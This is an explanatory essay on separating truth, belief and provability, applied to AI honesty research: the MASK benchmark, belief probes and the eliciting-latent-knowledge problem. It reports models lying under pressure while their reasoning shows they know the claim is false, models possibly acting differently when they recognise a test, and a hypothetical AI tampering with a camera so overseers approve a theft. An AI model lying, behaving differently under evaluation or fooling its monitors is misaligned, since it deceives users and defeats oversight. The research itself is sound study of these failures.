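# Confusing what is true, what an AI system believes and what can be proved about it

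## Truth, belief and proof as three separate claims

A level confusion is the error of treating what holds for one kind of claim as if it held for a related claim of another kind. For example, "the bridge will bear a lorry", "its engineer believes it will" and "she can demonstrate this to an inspector" are separate claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false. The philosopher William Alston described the error in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), having found it in several theories of knowledge. It also occurs in debates about artificial intelligence, where people argue about whether a system's answers are correct, what the system represents as true, and what anyone can prove or certify about either. People often present a finding about one of these as a finding about another.

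### The false-belief test

Psychologists have a simple test of whether a child separates belief from fact. The child watches Sally hide a marble in a covered basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a lidded box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. Children under about four say the box, where the marble is, and older children say the basket, where Sally left it. According to the LessWrong essay *The Useful Idea of Truth*, a three-year-old has only a model of where the marble is, while a four-year-old also has a model of where Sally thinks it is.

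Adults seldom confuse what Sally believes with what is true, but the same distinction is harder to notice in one's own case. Someone who asks herself whether the sky is blue, and then whether she believes it is blue, will nearly always get the same answer, so the two questions feel like one. The difference becomes noticeable when a prediction fails, because an agent's beliefs determine what it predicts but reality determines what happens. In the essay's example, an AI has stored a 98% probability that it is daytime when somebody ships its computer to another continent, where its sensors register a night sky. A well-designed system records that it had stored "day" while it was night outside, and it does not treat changing its memory as a way to change the sky.

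An inspector now has to certify, before Sally touches anything, where she will look. Certifying a claim means giving other people proof or evidence that is good enough to rely on. The inspector needs evidence about Sally, such as that she put the marble in the basket and was out of the room when Anne moved it. Opening the box would show only where the marble is. The evidence about Sally is good, but it would mislead the inspector if she had watched through the keyhole. If the inspector arrives late and has no evidence, Sally's belief is still the same.

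Honesty also differs from truthfulness. Suppose the experimenter asks Sally where the marble is. If she answers "in the basket", she is honest because she says what she believes, but she is not truthful because the marble is in the box. If she wants to keep the marble for herself and answers "in the box" to mislead the experimenter, she is dishonest but accidentally truthful. Formal definitions of honesty for language models must make the same distinction.

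Five expressions cover the claims in play:

- *p*: some statement about the world, here "the marble is in the basket".
- *A believes p*: the agent A represents p as true and relies on it across tasks, whatever A says.
- *A believes that A believes p*: A has a belief about A's own belief.
- *T proves p*: someone can derive p from the axioms of the system T by T's rules.
- *We can certify that A believes p*: other people have good enough grounds for the claim about A.

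Suppose T is a household ledger whose two axioms are that Sally put the marble in the basket and that things stay where their owners put them. These axioms imply that the marble is in the basket, even after Anne has moved it. With this ledger, or one that has no entry for the marble, examples are easy to find for every pair of claims.

| Pair | The first holds without the second | The second holds without the first |
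|---|---|---|
| p / A believes p | Anne secretly puts the marble back after Sally has seen her take it out | Anne moves the marble while Sally is away |
| p / A believes that A believes p | The marble is in the basket and Sally has never thought about it | Sally is sure what she believes, but the marble is in the box |
| p / T proves p | The marble is in the basket and the ledger has no entry for it | The ledger still puts the marble in the basket after Anne's move |
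| p / we can certify that A believes p | The marble is in the basket and nobody has evidence about Sally | The inspector saw Sally leave before Anne moved the marble |
| A believes p / A believes that A believes p | A toddler expects the marble in the basket but has no concept of belief | A man sincerely thinks he believes that lifts are safe, yet never dares to use one |
| A believes p / T proves p | Sally remembers the basket and the ledger has no entry | The ledger has the entry, but Sally saw Anne's move |
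| A believes p / we can certify that A believes p | Sally believes it and has left no trace of what she thinks | The inspector has good evidence but does not know about the keyhole |
| A believes that A believes p / T proves p | Sally is sure what she believes and the ledger has no entry | The ledger has the entry and Sally has never thought about the marble |
| A believes that A believes p / we can certify that A believes p | Sally is sure what she believes, but nobody else has any evidence | The inspector watches the toddler reach for the basket again and again |
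| T proves p / we can certify that A believes p | The ledger has the entry and nobody has evidence about Sally | The inspector watched Sally hide the marble, and the ledger has no entry |

An added assumption can restore a missing implication. If the ledger's axioms are all true and its rules never lead from truth to falsehood, then everything it proves is true. This guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption that the axioms are true.

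Current language models sometimes fail on the first pair in the table. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false first-person belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead. For beliefs attributed to a third person, such as "Mary believes that...", the drop for these models was only 1.6%.

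In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) investigated why models sometimes fail to confirm that a user holds a false belief the user has just stated. They gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with 18 different expressions in place of "believe" and 1,000 statements, half of them false. The right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, about 43% of the answers tried to check whether X was true. On false statements, those answers were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Across four verbs of belief, telling the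 models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task and are answering a different question from the one in the prompt. The numbers fit that conclusion, but every correct answer is yes, so an instruction that merely made the models more agreeable would produce a similar rise. The researchers guarded against this in a second experiment, which reduced the weight that a model's attention mechanism gives to the words of X. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71%, and the model could still tell almost as well that the same statements were false. The other nine models showed little or no such gain, and the study did not include closed frontier models.

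### Alston's account

Alston builds his levels by repeatedly adding a phrase to a proposition. The lowest level is any proposition p, the next is "S believes that p", the one above that is "S believes that S believes that p", and so on without end. "S knows that" and "S is justified in believing that" generate levels in the same way, and the phrases can be mixed, as in "S believes that S knows that p". The confusion is to assume that what is true of an item at one level is automatically true of the corresponding item at another.

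His best-known target is a sceptical argument. A man looks out of the window and believes he knows that a car is parked in front of his house. The sceptic argues that if an all-powerful spirit were producing the man's visual experience directly, the man would not know by sight that the car is there. The man does not know that no spirit is doing this, so the sceptic concludes that he does not know that the car is there.

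Alston does not dispute either premise but denies that the conclusion follows. He compares the case to eating. If my food is cardboard, it will not nourish me. But if I merely don't know that it isn't cardboard, nothing follows about whether it will nourish me, because that depends on what it is and not on what I know about it. In the same way, if light from a real car caused the man's experience in the ordinary manner, he knows about the car, whether or not he can rule out the spirit. Given a further, disputed assumption about what knowledge requires, the premises do support the conclusion that the man does not know *that he knows*. On this account, the argument is tempting because people mistake that higher-level conclusion for the lower-level one, that he does not know about the car.

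Alston separately treats a related distinction, between being justified in a belief and showing that one is justified. His dog knows a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain, though it cannot cite the chain as evidence and has no idea of what evidence is. A newspaper reader can learn the local news from a reliable paper without ever asking whether the paper is reliable. Neither needs to produce a defence first, because only a claim *about* the belief requires one.

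The philosopher Bruce Aune argued that nobody should accept a report, even one about the speaker's own mind, without background knowledge about the speaker and the circumstances. Alston agrees, but only about the listener. If you tell me that you have a headache, I know about it only through you, so I need grounds for thinking that you are in a position to know. You don't need those grounds to know it yourself. This difference matters for any system that reports on its own states. It might be right about itself, and even in a good position to be right, while the people reading its output have no reason yet to rely on it.

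### Knowing that one knows

The KK principle holds that whoever knows p also knows that they know p. If it is true, it closes much of the gap between the rungs. The sceptic about the parked car could then prove that the man does not know by showing that he does not know that he knows.

The logician Jaakko Hintikka gave the classic defence of the KK principle in 1962. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his defence using a demanding concept of knowledge, on which a person knows p only if no further inquiry could give them reason to stop believing it. Evidence that strong must also rule out the possibility that the person does not know p, since discovering that they did not know it would be a reason to stop believing it. Hintikka accepted that everyday knowledge, including that of animals and small children, may not meet this standard.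 Philosophers who hold that reflection alone can reveal whether a belief is well grounded tend to favour the principle. Those who think knowledge depends on the reliability of the process that produced the belief tend to reject it, because a person may know nothing about that process.

Timothy Williamson makes the main objection. In his example, someone feels freezing at dawn and hot by noon, but warms up too slowly to notice any change from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. Knowledge needs a margin for error, so if she knows at one instant that she feels cold, she must still feel cold an instant later; otherwise her belief was true only by luck. Applied to each millisecond from dawn onward, these two claims imply that she still feels cold at noon. She doesn't, so at some moments she must feel cold without being in a position to know it. The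 same argument applies to knowing, which people also gain and lose gradually.

*Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) gives a smaller model, which can be pictured as three posts in a row and a walker who cannot tell a post from its neighbour by sight. At the left post, she knows that she is not at the right one. At the middle post she would not know this, because she could not rule out being at the right post. But at the left post she cannot rule out being at the middle one, so she cannot rule out that she lacks this knowledge. If the three positions start out equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she knows is one half. Adding more middle positions that she cannot tell apart brings that probability as close to zero as one likes, although she still knows that she is not at the right post.

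The objection has drawn replies for two decades. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water next to a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, though the belief came very close to being false, which counts against the margin for error principle. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that Williamson's key premise is ambiguous and, once stated properly, no longer supports his conclusion. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, also reject Williamson's derivation.

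In *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, Tarnowski (2026) gives up the KK principle but defends a related one: whoever believes p knows that they believe it. He argues that people find out what they believe by considering p itself, not by observing an inner state they might misread, so the margin that applies to eyesight need not apply here. If he is right, a reflective adult who believes p also believes that they believe it, and the toddler example in the table does not apply to such an adult. He restricts the claim to adult humans capable of rational reflection, excluding animals, infants and unsophisticated artificial agents. Whether anything like it holds for a language model is therefore an open, empirical question. Even the full KK principle would be of limited use to an inspector, because it concerns what the knower is in a position to know and gives nobody else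 grounds for knowing it.

### Two objections to the distinction

Hauptli (2005), in *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism*, argues that Alston gives up too much to escape the sceptic. Rationalists wanted to hold only beliefs that they could justify. Alston requires only that a belief is in fact justified, whether or not anyone can show it. But a fideist, who holds that people must accept some truths on faith, can say the same about his own beliefs. Defending these beliefs with a higher-level argument does not help, because that argument will rest on some principle that again only has to be valid in fact. Hauptli concludes that the rationalist is eventually left with "blind" faith.

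This fails as a refutation because it depends on Alston's own distinction between being justified and showing that one is justified, but it is a sound warning. Someone who has to persuade other people can't do so by pointing out that her belief may well be justified. Similarly, a developer can answer an argument that a system *must* be unsafe by showing that it may well be safe, but that possibility gives the public no reason to rely on the system.

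The LessWrong essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* raises a different objection, to the scheme's underlying picture of beliefs as a map and reality as the territory. It argues that this picture assumes a territory before anyone has a standard of truth by which to check that assumption. It proposes counting a belief as true to the extent that it predicts experience. One reader replied with the example of a universe that consists of a finite grid of cells, each on or off. It makes sense to reason about a complete list of the cells' states, even though no creature in the grid could ever write it down. The author was not persuaded, and the two did not settle the matter. This dispute matters little here, because the essay still recommends the distinction for catching cases in which people mistake thoughts for reality. A prediction can differ from the experience that follows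 it, just as Sally's belief about the marble can differ from where the marble is.

### What a formal system can prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, such that a machine can check whether any given text is a correct derivation. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which is a much stronger property. After Anne moves the marble, the household ledger is consistent, because nothing in it conflicts, but it is unsound, because it proves that the marble is in the basket.

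In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved two theorems about such systems. The first is that any consistent formal system T with a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete: it can express some statement that it neither proves nor refutes. Gödel gave code numbers to statements and proofs, so that "this statement has a proof in T" becomes a claim about numbers, which T can express. He then built a sentence G that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in T". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) outlines the argument that follows. If T proved G, a proof of G would exist, and T could verify that it exists. T would then also prove the negation of G. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. G states exactly this, so G is true. A sound T does not prove the negation of G either, because the negation is false.

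"Unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* rejects the common interpretation of the theorem as showing that some truths are beyond all proof. Adding G to T as a new axiom makes G provable in one line, though the enlarged system will then have an unprovable sentence of its own. The theorem also doesn't apply to every system. For example, the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete.

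The second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The argument just given showed that *if* T is consistent, then G, and T can prove this implication itself. So if T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. T's inability to prove its consistency is not evidence that T is inconsistent, and for many systems mathematicians have convincing consistency proofs that use methods from outside the system. A proof from inside the system would give no reassurance, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Löb's theorem, a later result, sets related limits on what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

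The halting problem is the counterpart for computer programs. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can correctly determine which will happen for every program and input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "loops". The checker would therefore be wrong about that program. Running a program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but a program that is still running might halt later or never.

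Incompleteness also follows from this. If a sound system could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it does not, a machine could decide whether any given program halts by listing the system's proofs until it found one that settled the question. Turing showed that no such machine can exist. So for any sound system, some programs run for ever but the system cannot prove that they do. Turing's result rules out only a single method for all programs, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, and it too rules out only a general method.

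## Honesty tests that separate lying from being wrong

Developers often test a model's honesty by asking it factual questions and counting the correct answers. This count measures accuracy. But a lie is an answer that contradicts what the speaker believes, and the count doesn't measure what the model believes.

Suppose two models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A believes the truth on 80 of them and always says what it believes. Model B believes the truth on 95 but contradicts its belief on 15 of those.

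| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it believes the truth | 80 | 95 |
| Questions on which it contradicts its belief | 0 | 15 |
| Correct answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that are honest mistakes | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that are lies | 0 | 15 |

An examiner who sees only the models' answers and the answer key will give both models 80 marks. More knowledge would help A, but B already has correct beliefs about 15 of the 20 questions it gets wrong. Even a perfect score would not rule out lying. If B contradicted only its five false beliefs, it would answer all 100 questions correctly and lie on five of them, because the opposite of a false yes-or-no belief is true.

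*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers had been confusing accuracy with honesty. It cites a 2023 document in which the AI company Anthropic described its honesty tests as checks for "accurate and factual information". Larger models know more, so they look more honest on tests like these. Ren and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to measure a model's beliefs separately from its statements.

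### How MASK detects a lie

Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to accept the statement as true. They wrote 1,500 test items and made 1,000 public, keeping the other 500 private to detect models fitted to the public ones. Each item concerns a proposition whose truth value is known, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

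The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to draft a press statement or a grant proposal. In some scenarios, the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, gives the model a fact the user can't see and encourages it to tell the user something different. Others ask for invented statistics or disinformation, or test whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told. The prompts are designed to exclude new evidence for the false claim, which might change what the model believes, and obvious fiction, which would deceive nobody.

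The researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times, in separate conversations and in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers agree, the researchers treat the shared answer as the model's belief. The questions are about the subject itself, such as the poverty rate, rather than what the model thinks of it, so the method would work even on a model with no concept of belief. The researchers skip this step when the system prompt has already supplied the fact.

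A second language model, the judge, converts each reply into a value for the proposition. A program then compares the tested model's statement under pressure with its belief to see whether it lied, and its belief with the fact to see whether it was accurate. On the 100 questions above, A would have an accuracy of 80% and a lying rate of zero, and B would have an accuracy of 95% and a lying rate of 15%, provided that the neutral questions reveal what each model really believes.

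If the model avoids a definite answer under pressure, the researchers record an evasion. If its neutral answers conflict, or it doesn't know, they record no belief. Neither counts as a lie. The headline honesty score is 1 minus the proportion of lies, so a model can raise its score by evading questions or by having no stable beliefs.

The judge may make errors. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdict matched the automated procedure's in 86.4% of them. Their definition also requires an intent to deceive, which the procedure does not check. They relied on the scenarios to supply that intent.

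### Lying rates and the effect of scale

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The results for the four below show how much the headline score depends on cases that are neither honest nor lies.

| Model | Lies | Honest answers | Evasion or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
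| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lying rate, but it was also among the least often honest. In nearly three quarters of cases, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Among the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies, it lied in 49%, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The same problem affects the result on scale. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, on a scale from −1 to 1), while honesty fell (−0.60). But small models often lack beliefs about the topics in the test, so they have less opportunity to lie. When the researchers excluded the cases without a belief, the correlation for honesty was still negative but weaker.

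They also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if the model lied even once. This raised GPT-4o's lying rate from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. On this stricter measure, again excluding cases without a belief, they found no correlation between scale and honesty. The results therefore give more support to the claim that scale alone does not make models honest than to the claim that scale makes them lie.

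A later study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It summarises an experiment using the MASK method in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure. Models of similar size and accuracy but from different families differed widely in honesty, which suggests that how developers train a model affects its honesty more than its knowledge does.

### Scores from 2026

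Some newer models do much better. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, against about 45% for Code World Model, the model it reviews. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports tests of both factual accuracy and honesty. On factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. On MASK it was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview, a decline that a test of factual knowledge alone would have missed. Anthropic traces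 the decline to system prompts that steer the model towards conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. The model writes in its reasoning that the claim is false, then asserts it anyway, partly on the grounds that the request is "low-harm".

The reasoning also shows how hard it is to say what counts as a lie. A model that writes a moon-hoax believer's speech at a user's request may not be deceiving anyone. The AI company xAI has changed its scoring to allow for this. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model lied on 27% of items in a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. For later models, the company used MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.5 lied on 0.67% of items in that version and Grok 4.6 on 1.90%. Because the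 models and the scoring both changed, the drop from 27% to below 2% doesn't measure how much more honest the models became.

How readily a model follows instructions also affects its score. xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may have improved because it follows instructions better, whereas Mythos 5.1 did worse because it followed misleading system prompts more readily. In Ren and colleagues' own experiments, adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's score by 12 percentage points. The test therefore partly measures which instructions a model prioritizes.

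### Using the score as a safety criterion

Companies also use honesty scores to support safety claims. The LessWrong essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticises xAI for treating a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK as acceptable. A week after publishing that threshold, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding.

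Either position needs evidence about how lying in MASK relates to behaviour elsewhere, and there is little so far. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a social deduction game as the imposter, a role that requires deceiving the other players. It found no statistically significant relationship. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty and were about average as imposters. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and skill at deception in a game is different from a tendency to lie to users.

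Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The essay points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. The audit did not use MASK, but MASK is public, so a model could recognise its prompts and answer more honestly than it would in ordinary use.

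### From consistent answers to beliefs

MASK assumes that a model believes what it consistently says when nobody is pressing it, but this assumption can fail. A developer could train a model to repeat an official falsehood whenever someone asks about it neutrally, even though the model relies on the true answer in its calculations. The falsehood would pass every consistency check, and MASK would record it as the model's belief. MASK would then count the model as honest for repeating the falsehood under pressure and as lying for telling the truth.

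Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that anyone can identify a language model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. An economist can find out what a person believes by offering bets, since a person who wants money will bet on what she thinks more likely. A language model cannot collect the winnings and may not care about them. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in working out what to write. They set four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

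- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the representation mostly matches the facts.
- *Coherence*: it follows the rules of logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences, and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading it works across subjects, for example for both geography and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way an agent relies on a belief, when producing its output.

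Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on easy questions, so their standard does not confuse belief with truth. A system can still have false beliefs about harder questions. They compare identifying a system's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later can she discover that the speaker has false beliefs about economics.

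MASK gives some evidence of coherence, because it repeats its questions and asks about related details. Larger models passed these checks more often, which could mean that they have more stable beliefs or only that they have a more stable habit of saying the same thing. MASK does not test uniformity in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because it does not examine the model's internal activity. It also offers little evidence of use. Ren and colleagues illustrate belief with a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so gives directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. That would be evidence of use, but MASK mainly asks models to answer questions and does not set tasks of this kind.

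Herrmann and Levinstein also note that a model may temporarily update its beliefs on information in a prompt. MASK takes the belief from one conversation and the statement from another, so its verdict depends on the assumption that the pressure prompt changed what the model said but not what it believed. The ban on prompts with new evidence makes this assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it.

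Ren and colleagues also checked their labels by removing the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asking it whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the labels, though a model could give the same replies by checking its earlier statement against the facts, without any access to what it believed at the time. The result therefore doesn't settle whether a model can report on its own states.

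### Probes for truth, belief or common opinion

Researchers use a *probe* to look for beliefs inside a model. A probe is a small separate program that receives some of the model's internal activity and predicts a property of the sentence the model is processing. To build a probe for belief, researchers typically run the model on many sentences known to be true or false and train the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones. The probe doesn't see the sentences, so it can succeed only by using information in the model's activity.

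High accuracy alone does not show that a probe has found a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on their own data, which included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. A probe that detected what the model believed should have given a sentence and its negation opposite labels.

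Adding negations to the training data is easy, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. Researchers need sentences whose truth nobody disputes, and those sentences are also easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and, in Herrmann and Levinstein's words, "believed by most Westerners". A probe could learn any of these properties instead of truth and get the same score. Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels because it looks for a consistent property, one that has opposite values for a sentence and its negation. But the opinions of most Westerners can also be roughly consistent, so a property that passes this test may not be the model's own belief.

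Scoring a probe for a model's beliefs against the facts can mislead. In the example, Model A is wrong on 20 questions. A successful probe for A's beliefs should give the same wrong answers, so it would score only 80% against the answer key. A probe that scored 100% would have found information about the truth in A's activity, but not A's beliefs. To separate belief from common opinion, researchers would also need questions on which the model disagrees with most people, and finding those requires some independent evidence of what the model believes.

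Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's behaviour reliably changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark identified a direction in a model's internal activity that seemed to represent truth. They altered the activity so that a true sentence looked false along that direction, or a false one true, and checked whether the model's own verdict changed. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry should recommend taking one in the rain, and should do so less readily once researchers have pushed that representation towards "false". They add that nobody yet has a comprehensive test of use, because what a model does depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. A model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they will say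 different things.

### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Some critics reject the search altogether. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, since it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal a system was trained for with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Training a model to predict text might similarly lead it to represent which sentences are true.

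This reply removes an argument against beliefs in language models but doesn't show that the models have any. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the models may have none, and they report some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction that separates true from false sentences can differ between closely related groups, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be much less helpful to say that a model has beliefs if it has only a patchwork of such signals.

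Ren and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, a model without beliefs cannot lie. If a model has no beliefs, the contradictions they measured do not show that it is hiding something it knows. A user would still have reason to worry about a model that gives the right poverty rate in one conversation and a false one in another.

### Whether models keep belief and fact apart

A model can have trouble with other people's beliefs even when it has the facts right. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle user beliefs, with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. When users stated a belief in the first person, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. An earlier version of the study was *Belief in the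 Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024).

Ignorance of the facts does not explain these failures. Particle.news' *Stanford Study Finds Leading AI Models Fail to Distinguish Belief From Fact* reports that newer models were about 91% accurate at identifying facts, while older models scored 84.8% and 71.5% on comparable tests. But the newer models had improved little on false first-person beliefs, where their drop was 34.3%, compared with 38.6% for models from before May 2024.

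EMSNow's *LLMs like ChatGPT can't tell the difference between beliefs and facts* quotes Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid who was not involved in the study, calling the result evidence of "a structural weakness". Nguyen and Salim later ran one of the study's 13 tasks on ten other models and found the same failure, but their results count against that explanation, because instructing the models not to fact-check improved accuracy on false statements. Even with "I vaguely remember", the hardest wording they tried the instruction on, accuracy rose from 33% to 62%.

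The failure also depends on how sure the user claims to be. In the five largest models, accuracy stayed at 73% or higher when users said they were 0% to 80% confident of a claim. At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 percentage points, while accuracy on true claims hardly changed. These models seem to start checking the claim when the user sounds certain of it. If they could not represent a user's belief at all, they should have trouble at every level of confidence. Nguyen and Salim tested only single exchanges, so the instruction might lose its effect in a longer conversation. They also warn that the instruction could stop a model from correcting a misinformed user.

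## Training a model to report what it knows

Tests such as MASK use questions whose answers the testers know. Honesty would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether an AI system has tampered with the camera people use to watch it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs on such questions. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking. Developers can't directly reward a system for saying what it believes, because they can't see its beliefs. They can reward answers they judge to be true and hope this makes the system honest.

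### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with an imaginary vault, where an AI protects a diamond by operating the machinery. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose results look best to them.

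Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. People would approve this plan because the predicted video looks fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, so it seems to have the information that people lack. More cameras would help only until the AI found plans that fooled them all.

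Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. People are right in the simple cases, so the two reporters give the same answers there. If the AI later tampers with the camera in a way that nobody can notice, the translator will answer "no" and the simulator will answer "yes".

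Christiano and colleagues rejected any strategy for which they could describe one plausible case of failure. They rejected this one because the translator would score no higher than the simulator. They did not argue that training would produce the simulator.

### Truthful and honest answers in a formal model

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into mathematics. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In one of their examples, an agent learns to label pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks its labels. The diagram has four main variables:

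- *Y*: whether the code is in fact correct.
- *E*: the engineer's verdict.
- *D*: the agent's answer.
- *U*: the reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 if it does not.

The engineer can see whether simple code works, but when code contains a subtle bug, *Y* is latent for the engineer, who can only guess it from other evidence. The reward depends on the verdict, so it can reflect *Y* only as well as the engineer can judge it. The agent may judge *Y* better than the engineer even with the same evidence. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser scans to a human operator. The operator sees every point but can't interpret the scan, while the drone's AI can infer the shapes of nearby objects from it.

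The formalism describes the environment twice. The *true model* gives the actual causes and probabilities, and the agent's *subjective model* gives the causes and probabilities as the agent represents them. Write P(...) for a probability in the agent's subjective model, and *o* for everything that the agent observes before it answers. The two central definitions are then:

- The answer *y* is *truthful* if *Y* = *y*.
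- The answer *y* is *honest* if P(*Y* = *y*, given *o*) is at least as high as P(*Y* = *y′*, given *o*) for every other possible answer *y′*.

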